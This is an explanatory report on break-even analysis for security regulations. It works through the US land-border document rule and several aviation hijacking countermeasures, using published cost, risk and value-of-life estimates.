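# Break-even analysis for security mandates against rare catastrophic losses

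## How a break-even calculation works

Break-even analysis is a way to judge a rule whose benefits nobody can estimate with much confidence. The analyst starts from the rule's cost, which is usually easier to estimate, and works out how large the benefits would have to be to match it. Government economists also call this threshold analysis. Analysts often use it for security mandates, which legally require firms or public bodies to take set measures against deliberate attack, theft or intrusion. Examples include document checks at borders, passenger screening at airports, and rules on how a port operator or an AI developer guards its computer systems.

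A mandate of this kind costs money every year, while its benefit is hard to measure because it is attacks that do not happen. A break-even calculation does not solve this problem, but it narrows the question, for example to whether a particular set of measures could plausibly remove a fifth of the risk.

### Why governments weigh costs and benefits

In the United States the practice rests on presidential orders. McCabe (2026), in *EPA’s new way of evaluating pollution rules hands deregulators a sledgehammer*, traces it to 1981, when Ronald Reagan told agencies not to regulate unless the potential benefits to society outweighed the potential costs, so far as the law allowed. Bill Clinton's Executive Order 12866 of 1993, which still governs federal rulemaking, requires agencies to assess all the available options' costs and benefits, including those that are hard to quantify. The Office of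 Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, oversees this work and issues guidance on it (Robinson, *Guidance Is Not Enough*).

Agencies must do the fullest analysis for "economically significant" rules. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the unit of OMB that reviews draft rules, defines these in *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) as rules that affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, or that materially harm such things as jobs, competition or public safety. An agency sets out its estimates in an impact assessment, called a regulatory impact analysis in the US.

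Cass Sunstein, a law professor who ran OIRA from 2009 to 2012, makes a practical case for these calculations in *The Limits of Quantification* (2014), an article on benefits that are hard to measure. A government that pursues a goal by regulation will spend a definite sum on it, whether or not officials are open about the sum. Sunstein argues that estimating both costs and benefits guards against rules that are too lax as well as rules that are too strict.

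How far to take the principle is still in dispute. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said it would stop putting money values on the health benefits of certain air pollution rules, arguing that the old figures conveyed more certainty than the evidence warranted. McCabe, a former EPA official, objects that decision-makers now have no clear way to compare costs with benefits. In April, by contrast, the Department of Transportation issued a procedural rule that requires it to produce either a cost-benefit analysis or a reasoned finding that the case does not warrant one, according to National Law Review's *DOT Issues Final Rule to Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement, Rulemaking* (2026).

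### Why security benefits resist estimation

Economists can draw on decades of health studies to assess air pollution rules, but analysts of security rules have far less evidence. LaTourrette and Willis (2007), in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, list what an estimate would have to establish: how, where and when terrorists will attack, how vulnerable the targets are, what the consequences would be, and how much a regulation lowers the risk. Both worked at RAND, a non-profit research organisation, and wrote the paper to help US border officials assess a document rule.

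Three quantities capture most of this list.

- λ (lambda) is the number of catastrophic incidents a year without the mandate. It can be a fraction: λ = 0.1 means one incident every ten years on average.
- L is the average loss per incident, in money.
- R is the risk reduction, the share of the expected loss that the mandate removes. It runs from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the mandate removes the whole risk).

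The attack rate and the loss are uncertain for different reasons. The attack rate depends on the intentions and abilities of people who hide both. The loss includes indirect economic and emotional effects, which Sunstein thinks make it exceptionally hard to put a monetary value on a terrorist attack even when an agency can describe the likely damage. He uses terrorism to illustrate how little an agency may know, since officials may be sure that a rule makes an attack less likely but unable to say how likely an attack was to begin with or what would follow from one.

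R is hard to estimate because attackers respond to defences. When one target becomes harder to hit, some attackers move to another target or method, which economists call displacement. Lakdawalla, in *Comment on Cost-Benefit Analysis of Homeland Security Regulation*, gives the example of a prominent Manhattan tower. Fences, guards and metal detectors make the tower safer, but they also make other buildings relatively more attractive to a terrorist group. An evacuation plan saves lives at the tower without pushing the attack elsewhere. (This assumes, as he acknowledges, that terrorists care more about spectacular damage to a famous building than about the exact number of dead.) R therefore has to cover every target attackers might choose, since a measure could stop nine in ten attacks at one building and still have an R close to zero for the country.

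LaTourrette and Willis deal with this by measuring total risk across many scenarios, each pairing one type of attack with one target. They multiply the loss in each scenario by its yearly probability and add up the results. The total is the baseline expected loss, the average yearly loss without the mandate, which equals λL in the notation used here. If a mandate only moves attacks from guarded to unguarded places, the total hardly changes, so the mandate's calculated benefit is close to zero.

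### The condition and its solutions

Suppose a mandate removes a share R of the baseline expected loss. What remains is (1 − R)λL, so the yearly benefit is

λL − (1 − R)λL = RλL.

Write C for the yearly cost that the mandate adds. The mandate pays for itself when the benefit is at least as large as the cost:

RλL ≥ C.

The rest of the method consists of solving this line for whichever quantity is least known. LaTourrette and Willis solve it for the risk reduction. Dividing both sides by λL gives the critical risk reduction, the smallest R at which the mandate breaks even:

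R* = C/(λL).

An analyst who has some evidence on how well the measures work, but little idea how often attacks would come, can divide by RL instead. The result is the break-even incident rate, the lowest baseline rate at which the mandate pays:

λ* = C/(RL).

The analyst can also keep R and λ combined. Their product, Rλ, is the number of average-sized incidents that the mandate prevents each year, and it must reach C/L for the mandate to break even. For an incident of another size, such as a particular attack scenario, the analyst divides C by the loss in that scenario. Officials find this version easy to explain because it gives results like "one attack every so many years". LaTourrette and Willis consider it less informative for measures that do not target one specific kind of attack, because it leaves out how likely the scenario was without the measure. For example, a rule that must prevent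 one bombing every 50 years to break even cannot do so if such bombings would otherwise happen only once every 500 years.

An invented example shows how the versions fit together. A mandate costs C = $100 million a year. Without it, analysts expect λ = 0.1 incidents a year, with an average loss of L = $5 billion. The baseline expected loss is 0.1 × $5 billion, or $500 million a year, so

R* = $100 million / $500 million = 20%.

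The mandate has to remove a fifth of the risk, which means preventing $100 million / $5 billion = 0.02 incidents a year, or one every 50 years. Suppose engineers have tested the measures and believe they would remove half of the risk. The break-even rate is then λ* = $100 million / (0.5 × $5 billion) = 0.04, so the mandate at least breaks even if incidents would otherwise happen at least once every 25 years. If the measures removed only a tenth of the risk, the break-even rate would be one incident every five years.

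The critical risk reduction is very sensitive to the incident rate. With C and L unchanged, the figures run as follows.

| Incidents a year (λ) | Average interval | Baseline expected loss (λL) | Critical risk reduction (R*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 years | $1 billion | 10% |
| 0.1 | 10 years | $500 million | 20% |
| 0.05 | 20 years | $250 million | 40% |
| 0.02 | 50 years | $100 million | 100% |
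| 0.01 | 100 years | $50 million | 200% |

Halving either λ or L doubles R*, because the two enter the formula only as a product. Errors in the two estimates therefore multiply. An analyst who sets both the rate and the average loss at twice their true values will report an R* of 20% when the correct figure is 80%.

In the last row R* is above 1, which no mandate can achieve. The cost exceeds the entire expected loss, so even measures that worked perfectly would not break even. In the example, this happens whenever incidents occur less than once every 50 years. LaTourrette and Willis take this result to mean that the rule clearly fails on cost-benefit grounds.

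A mandate that costs nothing is worth adopting if it reduces risk at all, and one that saves money overall is worth adopting whatever its effect on risk. If λ = 0, there is no expected loss to reduce, so the only mandate worth adopting is one that saves money for other reasons. R* is undefined in this case because calculating it would mean dividing by zero. Here λ is the true rate, and a record with no incidents doesn't show that it is zero, because a real risk may not have caused an incident yet.

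### Annualised cost and the value of a life

Both sides of the condition are yearly sums of money, so analysts first have to convert costs and losses into that form.

Security spending tends to be uneven, because a firm buys equipment at the start and then pays for staff and upkeep. Analysts convert this spending into an annualised cost, the equal yearly amount with the same total value at a stated discount rate. The discount rate is the percentage by which a sum loses value for each year it lies in the future. For a one-off cost K spread over n years at a rate r, the yearly amount is K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n). For example, a mandate might require $300 million at the outset and $60 million at the end of each year for ten years. At a rate of 3%, the initial outlay comes to about $35 million a year, and adding the yearly $60 million gives an annualised cost of about $95 million. At 7%, the figures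 are about $43 million and $103 million.

LaTourrette and Willis used the same two rates over ten years, following OMB guidance. The lower rate reflects how people trade present against future consumption, and the higher rate reflects the pre-tax return on private capital. They assumed the same expected loss every year, so the annualised loss equals the yearly loss at any discount rate. If the threat grows over the decade, the true expected loss is higher and R* is lower. In the invented example, using 7% instead of 3% raises R* from 19% to about 20.5%, a much smaller change than doubling or halving λ would cause.

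Deaths are harder to convert into money, and many people dislike the attempt. The usual tool is the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay to avoid small risks. Sunstein stresses that agencies do not use it to price any particular person's life. If people will pay at most $90 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, 100,000 of them would together pay $9 million for a measure that prevents one death among them on average. US agencies used about $9 million when Sunstein wrote in 2014. Much of the evidence comes from the extra wages workers receive for dangerous jobs. Sunstein grants that this evidence is noisy, since a car worker may not know the factory's risks and has many other reasons for taking the job.

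The dollar value assigned to a life can change the result considerably. Suppose the $5 billion loss in the example is an attack that kills 300 people and destroys property worth $2.3 billion. At $9 million a life, the deaths account for $2.7 billion. LaTourrette and Willis, writing seven years before Sunstein, used values of $3 million and $6 million. At $3 million, the total loss falls to $3.2 billion, and R* rises from 20% to 31%. A cruder method adds up medical bills and lost work. It omits pain and lost quality of life, and LaTourrette and Willis treat its results as a lower bound.

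### What official guidance asks for

In a passage of Circular A-4 that Sunstein reproduces, OMB tells US agencies to carry out a threshold or "break-even" analysis when benefits or costs that they cannot quantify are likely to be important. The agency has to work out how small the unquantified benefits could be before the rule's net benefits fell to zero. It should also say, where it can, which unquantified effects matter most and why.

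The 2003 edition of Circular A-4 is in force again. OMB replaced it in November 2023 with an edition that applied to proposed rules from March 2024. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, says the government rescinded the 2023 edition and reinstated the 2003 one in January 2025; *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* puts the change in February. In April 2025, OMB's director, Russell Vought, also revoked the 2023 edition of Circular A-94, which gives guidance on discount rates for federal programmes, and reinstated the 1992 edition (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*). Criticism of the underlying White House requirement continued in November 2026, when *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck, 2026) relayed an argument by Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant that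 the requirement gives little useful guidance on tax and benefit rules.

The reversal affects break-even analysis mainly through the discount rate. Cordes, who reviewed the 2023 draft for OMB, notes that it proposed a default rate of 1.7%, which he thought too precise and possibly too low. A low rate reduces the annualized cost of equipment bought at the outset, so it slightly lowers R*.

The UK Treasury's appraisal manual, the Green Book, calls a break-even value a switching value, meaning the level an uncertain input would have to reach for the recommendation to change. R* and λ* are both switching values. The standard UK discount rate is 3.5%. Cordes breaks it down into 1.5% for people's preference for having things sooner and 2% for expected growth, on the reasoning that a richer future population gains less from each extra pound.

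### Sunstein's defence and the main objection

Agencies used break-even analysis for years without much theory behind it. Sunstein set out to supply that theory, starting with a case in which officials had not done a formal break-even analysis. In 2014 the US Department of Transportation required rear-view cameras in new vehicles. It estimated the cost at $546 million to $620 million and the benefits it could measure at $265 million to $396 million. To justify the gap, it cited benefits it could not measure, such as sparing parents the anguish of running over their own children. On most reasonable assumptions, the gap was at least $200 million. In a formal break-even analysis, the department would have published that figure and asked whether the unmeasured benefits were worth that much.

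Sunstein anticipates the objection that the method may be only a hunch, or a roundabout way for an agency to say that it favours precaution. He replies that agencies can discipline the method, and that they are best placed to do so when they know a lower or upper bound. If a rule costs $200 million a year and its benefits are certainly worth at least that much, officials can go ahead without knowing the exact figure. In the case of the invented mandate, experts might disagree about the attack rate but all accept that it is at least one in 20 years. R* would then be at most 40%, and good evidence that the measures remove half of the risk would be enough to justify the mandate.

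Where no bounds are available, Sunstein would have agencies look for comparable cases that already carry a money value. The value of a statistical life can serve as a ceiling for many harms that fall short of death. Where there are no comparisons either, the agency should say what information is missing and under what conditions the benefits would justify the costs, which he calls conditional justification. Security mandates will often need this approach. Comparisons help with L, since other agencies have already valued deaths and injuries, but they can't supply the rate at which a particular group of attackers will strike.

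The main objection to the method is that it shows what a rule must achieve but gives no evidence that the rule will achieve it. LaTourrette and Willis make this point about their own work. Their central estimates of R* for the border rule ran from 7% to 13%, but the calculation did not establish whether document checks would remove 10% of terrorism risk or 1%. An agency that wants a rule can call a 20% reduction modest while opponents call it fanciful, and the calculation can't show who is right. To address this, LaTourrette and Willis recommend better models and simulations, expert judgement and evaluation of existing programmes.

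The objection is stronger against favourable results, which need support from outside the calculation. When R* is above 1, the mandate fails the test even if it removes all of the risk, so better evidence on effectiveness could not change the result, though better evidence on the expected loss could. A low R* also doesn't show whether some other measure would do better. Mercatus Center's *A Framework for Evaluating Counterterrorism Regulations* recommends comparing the effectiveness of alternatives and the benefits that each one forgoes, which requires more than a break-even figure for a single rule. In the invented example, a mandate that costs $100 million and removes 25% of the risk passes the test with a net benefit of $25 million a year, but one that costs $40 million and removes 20% has a net benefit of $60 million. Revesz (2014), in *Quantifying Regulatory Benefits*, a reply to Sunstein,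 welcomes the push for break-even analysis unless it draws attention and money away from measuring benefits.

Rare catastrophes add two difficulties to these. There are too few past incidents for analysts to find λ by counting them. Ten years without an attack are compatible with a rate of either 0.1 or 0.01. In the example, the mandate has to remove a fifth of the risk to break even if the rate is 0.1, and it can never break even if the rate is 0.01. The average loss, L, is also hard to estimate because it depends on events that nobody has yet seen. Where losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones are rare but make up much of the average, a single future incident could cost more than all the earlier ones together, and the average of past incidents may fall far short of L.

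## The US land-border document rule

When LaTourrette and Willis wrote their paper in 2007, US citizens returning by land from Canada or Mexico did not need a passport, nor did many visitors from Canada, Bermuda and Mexico. In 2004 Congress had told the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to plan a reliable way of checking the identity and citizenship of people entering the country. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the DHS agency in charge of border posts, and the State Department responded by proposing the Western Hemisphere Travel Initiative. At land crossings, it would require US citizens to show a passport, a new and cheaper passport card, or a card from one of CBP's trusted-traveller schemes.

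The consulting firm Industrial Economics estimated the cost for CBP and hired RAND to work on the benefits. Travellers would have to pay for documents, and some would give up trips instead. The government would install and run card readers and do more secondary inspections. Annualised over ten years, the total ranged from $260 million to $520 million, depending on which documents CBP accepted, which children it exempted, how cross-border travel changed and the discount rate. CBP's preferred version accepted the cards and exempted children under 16. With steady traffic and a 3% discount rate, it would cost $360 million a year, which is C in this report's notation.

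### An insurance model in place of an attack count

There had been too few attacks in the United States to estimate a rate from them, so LaTourrette and Willis took the baseline expected loss, λL, from a model that Risk Management Solutions (RMS) had built to help insurers estimate their exposure to terrorism. RMS was also a partner in the RAND centre that produced the study. The model covers more than 3,000 urban targets and 37 kinds of attack, from a 600-pound bomb to a five-kiloton nuclear device. Each pairing of attack and target is a scenario, which needs a yearly probability and a loss.

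The probabilities come from experts, whom RMS brings together twice a year. They first judge how likely any attack is in the coming year, whether it would be a single attack or a coordinated set, whether others would follow within the year, and whether an attempt would succeed. They draw on past attacks and on signs such as how often Arabic media mention particular cities and targets. RMS turns their judgements into three threat outlooks, called reduced, standard and increased. In the standard outlook, most attacks are medium-sized, and there is a small chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack.

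The experts then divide the overall probability among scenarios. They sort cities into eight tiers, and the ten highest-ranked cities receive 89% of the probability. They also sort 35 types of target into eight groups, with government buildings in the first and power plants, dams and railway networks in the last. They assign lower probabilities to attacks that require more skill, labour, time and money, and they rate the most likely kinds of attack as thousands of times more probable than the least likely.

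In simplified form, the probability of a scenario is the overall attack rate multiplied by the shares for the city, the target and the weapon. Suppose the experts expected one successful attack every two years and assigned 10% of the risk to one city, 5% of the city's share to one building there, and 1% of the building's share to one weapon. The scenario's rate would be 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.000025 a year, or once in 40,000 years. If the attack would cost $10 billion, the scenario would add $250,000 a year to the expected loss.

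RMS estimates the loss in each scenario from physical models of how far a blast, fire or toxic cloud would spread. The affected area can be less than 100 metres across for a small bomb, or several hundred square kilometres for a nuclear or outdoor biological attack. RMS combines these models with data on the buildings in the area and the people likely to be inside. All the attacks modelled for the RAND study take place on a weekday afternoon, when most buildings are fullest, which raises the casualty estimates.

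Under the standard outlook, the scenarios together cause an average of 450 deaths, about 8,350 injuries (7,120 of them minor) and $1.3 billion in property losses a year. Just over half of the property losses come from business lost at premises that police have closed after an attack.

The model covers only what commercial property insurance and workers' compensation normally pay for. It therefore leaves out government property and staff, even though government buildings head the list of target types. It also leaves out private homes, psychological harm, legal liability, the wider economic damage from an attack, and anyone who is not at work, such as shoppers, hotel guests and airline passengers. It under-represents energy and communications sites because their insured value is low compared with the disruption their loss would cause. LaTourrette and Willis conclude that the model probably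 understates the total loss, which would make their R* too high.

### From modelled losses to a critical risk reduction

To get a yearly loss in dollars, LaTourrette and Willis had to put a value on the casualties. With a value of a statistical life of $3 million, the deaths come to 450 × $3 million, or $1.35 billion. Injuries add about $0.1 billion under the method they call willingness to pay, and property adds $1.3 billion. The total is about $2.7 billion, so

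R* = $360 million / $2.7 billion = 13%.

The highest valuation raises the expected loss to $5.2 billion and lowers R* to 7%. The table gives the results for all five valuations. "Half" and "double" mean half and twice the expected loss under the standard outlook.

| How casualties are valued | Expected loss, standard risk | R*, half | R*, standard | R*, double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical costs and lost work | $2.1 billion | 35% | 17% | 8.7% |
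| Willingness to pay, $3 million a life | $2.7 billion | 26% | 13% | 6.6% |
| Quality of life, $3 million a life | $3.2 billion | 22% | 11% | 5.6% |
| Willingness to pay, $6 million a life | $4.1 billion | 18% | 8.8% | 4.4% |
| Quality of life, $6 million a life | $5.2 billion | 14% | 6.9% | 3.5% |

Excluding the first row, which LaTourrette and Willis regard as a lower bound on the loss, R* is 7% to 13% at standard risk. It rises to 14% to 26% if the loss is half as large and falls to 3.5% to 6.6% if the loss is twice as large. The cost estimates widen the range further. If the rule costs $520 million, it would need to remove 19% of a $2.7 billion loss to break even, while at $260 million it would need to remove 5% of a $5.2 billion loss.

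The value placed on a death matters most. Raising it from $3 million to $6 million cuts R* from 13% to 8.8% under the willingness-to-pay method. R* falls by less than half because the property losses stay the same.

The treatment of injuries matters less, although the two methods differ a great deal. The willingness-to-pay figures come from wage studies that do not distinguish between mild and severe injuries, so LaTourrette and Willis valued every injury above the minor category at $79,000. This gives spinal cord damage the same value as a simple broken bone, which they think probably undervalues the severe injuries.

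The quality-of-life method values each injury as a fraction of a death, using data on car crashes. At $3 million a life, a critical injury counts for $2.43 million and a moderate one for $330,000. The total for all injuries is then about $0.6 billion a year instead of $0.1 billion, and R* drops from 13% to 11%. Oddly, the method gives severe injuries a lower value ($210,000) than the less serious category below them ($480,000), because a large proportion of the severe injuries in the crash data left no lasting effects.

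Both methods rely on accidents at work or on the road. People tend to find a risk less acceptable when they have little control over it and when it could kill thousands at once, so they might pay more to avoid the same injury from a terrorist attack. LaTourrette and Willis knew of no accepted study that had measured this.

### What the government published

The final rule appeared in the Federal Register (2008), the US government's official journal, on 3 April 2008. It was to take effect on 1 June 2009, according to GAO (2008), the congressional audit office. CBP included a break-even analysis for the land border that used the same RMS model and five valuations. The cost estimate had fallen to $314 million a year at a 7% discount rate. R* ranged from 5.5% to 14% at standard risk and from 2.8% to 27% across all three risk levels.

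In the notice, CBP also compared the rule with three stricter alternatives. Requiring a full passport from every US traveller, including children and cruise passengers, would have cost $6.7 billion over 13 years, against $2.7 billion for the rule CBP adopted. CBP rejected that option as too costly and burdensome for people it considered low-risk. It may well have been right, but it did not estimate how much terrorism risk each option would remove. Exempting children and most cruise passengers lowers C and may also lower R, so CBP could not establish which option offered the largest net benefit without those estimates.

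A separate CBP study of border technology may matter more to the rule's case than the terrorism model does. CBP found that standard documents with radio chips could shorten queues at the border, saving as much as $2.4 billion between 2009 and 2018 at a 7% discount rate, or $3.3 billion at 3%. After subtracting costs, it put the potential net benefit at up to $0.9 billion or $1.7 billion respectively. If travellers saved that much time, the rule's benefits would exceed its costs even if it prevented no attacks. CBP presented these as upper figures and left them out of the break-even table. Even a partial saving would lower R*, which halves if shorter queues cover half of the rule's cost.

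LaTourrette and Willis's cost figure also leaves out any loss of trade with Canada and Mexico, which they warn stricter document checks could cause. CBP modelled the effect of forgone trips on eight border areas and found that it was less than 1% of the local economy in most of them.

### Total risk, avoided scenarios and displacement

LaTourrette and Willis could have asked how many attacks of one particular kind the rule would have to prevent. They try this with a nuclear bomb. The RMS model contains 740 nuclear scenarios, with losses from $2 billion to $625 billion and an average of $42 billion. Dividing a yearly cost of $425 million by the average gives 0.01, so the rule would pay for itself if it prevented one nuclear detonation every 100 years. For the worst scenario, the interval is about 1,400 years. (The $425 million does not match CBP's preferred version of the rule. At $360 million,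 the interval for an average detonation is about 117 years.)

Preventing one nuclear detonation a century may be harder than it sounds, because the figure leaves out how often detonations would occur without the rule. In the model, preventing nuclear attacks could cover the rule's $360 million cost by itself only if those attacks made up at least 13% of the $2.7 billion expected loss and the rule stopped every one of them. If they made up less, the rule would also have to prevent other kinds of attack.

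LaTourrette and Willis prefer total risk partly because it includes the more likely, smaller attacks along with the rare catastrophes, and partly because it accounts for displacement, in which attackers switch to a different attack. Suppose a rule prevents a $5 billion attack that a group would otherwise carry out once every 50 years. An analyst who counts avoided scenarios credits the rule with $100 million a year. But if the group carries out a different attack each time and causes $4 billion of damage, total expected loss falls by only $20 million a year, a fifth of the credited benefit. Lakdawalla concludes that governments should minimize protective measures that simply expose other targets to attack.

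Document checks at land borders leave attackers many alternatives. A group that can no longer drive across with weak papers might fly in, obtain genuine documents or recruit people who already live in the country. LaTourrette and Willis did not simulate such displacement, because they used the model only to estimate the risk without the rule. Displacement therefore does not affect their R* of 7% to 13%. It does affect the true R, which readers must compare with R* and which the paper does not estimate.

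The RMS model would also have had trouble estimating some kinds of displacement, such as how many attacks would move from a guarded office tower to an unguarded one nearby. Each target in the model can have its own security level, so a heavily guarded building such as the White House can be given a lower likelihood of attack. But RMS had too little information to set these levels individually for many targets, and nearly all targets of the same type have the same one.

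LaTourrette and Willis think scenario counts still suit measures aimed at one type of weapon or target, where only a few scenarios matter. They also accept that when the worst possible losses would be catastrophic or irreversible, a measure to limit them might be justified even if it fails a break-even test based on average loss.

### Farrow and Shapiro's critique

DHS came to rely on break-even analysis for its security rules. Farrow and Shapiro (2009), in *The Benefit-Cost Analysis of Security Focused Regulations*, object that such rules had largely been exempt from the benefit-cost analysis that is routine for transport, environmental and safety rules. One reason given was that the probabilities and consequences were too complex or too poorly understood. Farrow and Shapiro argue that DHS's break-even calculations rest on implicit assumptions. They propose a framework based on expected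 costs and suggest ways for DHS to move towards explicit benefit-cost analysis, though they expect this to be difficult.

Society's expected cost is λL without a rule and C + (1 − R)λL with it. The rule is worthwhile if it lowers this cost, which is equivalent to the break-even condition, but applying the test requires an estimate or range for R. Suppose experts thought document checks were equally likely to remove 5% or 20% of a $2.7 billion annual risk. The rule would lose $225 million a year at 5% and gain $180 million at 20%. The average is a loss of $22.5 million, so the rule narrowly fails. An official who had only the 13% break-even figure could approve the rule because a 20% reduction is possible.

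LaTourrette and Willis explicitly assume that the threat stays the same for ten years. Their border calculation also applies R* to all the risk in the RMS model, which covers attacks by domestic as well as foreign groups. A check at a land crossing can do little about attackers who are already in the country or who arrive by air. If only a quarter of the modelled risk came from people who would cross a land border, the rule would have to remove more than half of that quarter to reach an R* of 13%. An official who has not made this adjustment may think 13% is a modest requirement.

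CBP wanted to go beyond break-even analysis, so in November 2011 it sponsored a workshop run by RAND and Industrial Economics. *Assessing the Benefits of U.S. Customs and Border Protection Regulatory Actions* (2012), by Greenfield, Willis and LaTourrette, describes the discussion. The specialists who attended used the border rule as their common example and were more cautious than Farrow and Shapiro. They thought a full benefit-cost analysis was probably neither attainable nor desirable with so much uncertainty, and recommended break-even analysis that described more fully the conditions under which a rule's benefits would justify its costs. Some pointed out that if the probability of attack is truly unknowable, the two methods use the same information, arranged differently. One participant thought that numerical analysis might expose a bad rule but would rarely help officials choose among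 reasonable ones. Officials could still explain logically how a rule would reduce attacks and estimate the size of its largest effects.

The two positions overlap, since the workshop also wanted DHS to explain how its rules are supposed to work, but they differ on whether a rough estimate of R is better than none. A rough estimate would have been useful for the border rule. The strictest alternative cost nearly two and a half times as much as the final rule, and even a broad range for the extra risk it would remove could have helped settle whether it was worth the money. Work on explicit estimates has continued with *Retrospective Benefit–Cost Analysis of Security-Enhancing and Cost-Saving Technologies* (Farrow and von Winterfeldt 2020), which adapted a benefit-cost model of technological change to homeland security research projects, where data are also sparse and the security benefits very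 uncertain.

### Does expert judgement solve the missing-data problem?

The RMS model solves part of this problem by estimating losses from attacks that have never happened, which a count of past attacks could not do. Engineers know a good deal about how a bomb damages a building, and the model combines this knowledge with property and census records of what stands nearby and how many people are likely to be there. It also applies one set of assumptions to thousands of scenarios, so analysts can compare different rules against the same baseline.

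For the attack rate, the model relies on expert judgement because the historical record is too thin to count from. The experts start from that same record and add what they know about terrorists' aims and abilities, which may well improve the estimate. But if they set the overall rate at twice its correct value, R* comes out at half its correct value, however good the engineering is.

*Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* criticises officials for assessing relative risk when they should assess absolute risk. Experts could rank cities and weapons perfectly by risk and still badly misjudge the total number of attacks. Small errors about the rarest weapons also matter because, at an average loss of $42 billion per nuclear detonation, each percentage point added to the yearly chance of one raises the expected yearly loss by $420 million, which is more than the rule costs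 per year.

The published ranges do not show how wrong the experts might be. LaTourrette and Willis found the overall uncertainty hard to characterise, so they halved and doubled the standard estimate, but the error could be larger. If the true expected loss were a tenth of the $2.7 billion estimate, R* would be 133% and the rule could never pay for itself through reduced terrorism. Such an error would take a long time to detect. An average of 450 deaths a year could come from one attack every ten years that killed 4,500 people, so several years without an attack would be only weak evidence that the estimate was too high.

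The workshop recommended that DHS adopt common standards for gathering expert judgements. Standards would make the estimates easier to examine and compare, but would not provide the missing attack data needed to check them.

Even with a reliable baseline, analysts would not know R, and a good estimate of R might not settle whether the rule is worthwhile. If document checks removed exactly 10% of the risk, the rule would break even at an expected loss of $3.6 billion. It would pass if each life were valued at $6 million but fail at $3 million. Of the methods LaTourrette and Willis consider for estimating R, only evaluating actual programmes provides direct evidence. The workshop suggested phasing in or piloting rules so that analysts could compare places with and without them. Such a trial at a land border could soon show whether inspectors caught more false documents. It would take far longer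 to show any change in the number of attacks, and analysts would still have to judge how many attacks each intercepted document had prevented.

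## Aviation security

LaTourrette and Willis had a model of the threat but no estimate of what document checks would achieve, so they solved for the risk reduction. Mark Stewart, a civil engineer at the University of Newcastle in Australia, and John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, instead estimate how well a security measure performs and solve for the attack rate at which it breaks even, λ* = C/(RL). Officials then have to judge whether attacks would happen that often.

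### Three measures against hijacking

*Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security* (Stewart and Mueller, 2013) compares three ways of making it harder for a small group to seize an airliner and crash it into a chosen target, as happened on 11 September 2001.

Secondary barriers are lightweight gates that the crew put across the aisle before anyone opens the cockpit door in flight. An armoured door gives little protection while it is open, and trained attackers might need only seconds to get through. A barrier costs about $30,000, so fitting 6,000 US aircraft would cost $180 million. Stewart and Mueller round this up to $200 million and spread it over 20 years at 3%, which gives C = $13.5 million a year.

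Air marshals are armed officers who travel among the passengers. Their service had a budget of $950 million in 2011, and airlines lost perhaps another $250 million by giving them free seats, usually in first class, which brings the total to $1.2 billion a year. A third programme trains pilots who volunteer to carry guns in the cockpit and costs $22 million a year.

Stewart and Mueller base their loss estimate on the 2001 attacks, which cost up to $200 billion in deaths, damage and lost output. They take $100 billion as an upper bound for one aircraft because two of the four aircraft did most of the harm. Their lower figure, $10 billion, is for a repeat of the attack on the Pentagon. They use L = $50 billion as the central value.

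### How the layers combine

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport security, describes its defences as 21 layers. Stewart and Mueller model the layers that could stop a hijacking as a series, so an attack succeeds only if it gets past every one. If the layers work independently, the attack's chance of success is the product of its chances of getting past each layer.

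They assume that each of 11 layers before boarding, from intelligence work to the checkpoint, stops 10% of the attempts that reach it. The share that gets on board is 0.9 multiplied by itself 11 times, or 31%. Passengers then stop 5% of what is left, the flight crew 10%, other police officers who happen to be on board 1%, and the armoured door 75%:

0.31 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.99 × 0.25 = 6.6%.

The existing layers therefore stop about 93% of attempts, and a new measure can act only on the remaining 6.6%. A barrier as effective as the door would stop three-quarters of these, or 5% of all attempts. Marshals fly on fewer than 5% of US flights, according to published estimates, though a former director of the service said the share was above 5%. Stewart and Mueller deliberately assume that marshals would be on 10% of hijacked flights and would always win. Marshals would then stop a tenth of the 6.6%,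 or about 0.7% of all attempts. Armed pilots on a quarter of flights would stop 1.7%. Stewart and Mueller round these figures to 1% and 2%.

| Measure | Yearly cost | Share of all attempts stopped | Break-even attempts a year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary barriers | $13.5 million | 5% | 0.005 | 200 years |
| Armed pilots | $22 million | 2% | 0.02 | 50 years |
| Air marshals | $1.2 billion | 1% | 2.4 | 5 months |
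| Barriers, twice the armed pilots, a quarter of the marshals | $357.5 million | 6% | 0.12 | 8 years |

Marshals also fail to break even under much more generous assumptions. If they stopped 2% of attempts and each attack cost $100 billion, attempts would have to occur more than once every two years for marshals to break even. Barriers would break even with only one attempt every 22 years, even if they stopped 3% of attempts and an attack cost $10 billion.

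Stewart and Mueller suggest the alternative in the last row, which combines fewer marshals with barriers and extra pilots. Keeping all the marshals would cost another $900 million a year and stop only 0.1% more attempts. The remaining marshals still account for most of the package's cost. Without them, the barriers and extra pilots would cost $57.5 million and break even at about one attempt every 50 years.

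A measure's added value depends on what is already in place. If the cockpit door were half as effective, the same marshals would stop 1.7% of all attempts instead of 0.7%. If checkpoint screening caught half of all hijackers instead of a tenth, the marshals would stop only 0.4% of attempts. Examining existing layers one at a time can therefore be misleading. Removing any one of the 11 pre-boarding layers would let through only another 0.7% of attempts, so each might look dispensable, but removing all 11 would let through another 14.5%. A mandate that requires several measures needs to be tested as a whole as well as measure by measure.

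The break-even rates in the table are not quite the λ* of the earlier sections. They count every attempt that would succeed if there were no defences at all, whereas λ counts only the incidents that would occur without the mandate but with other defences working. Marshals remove a tenth of the risk that the other layers leave, so R = 0.1 and

λ* = $1.2 billion / (0.1 × $50 billion) = 0.24,

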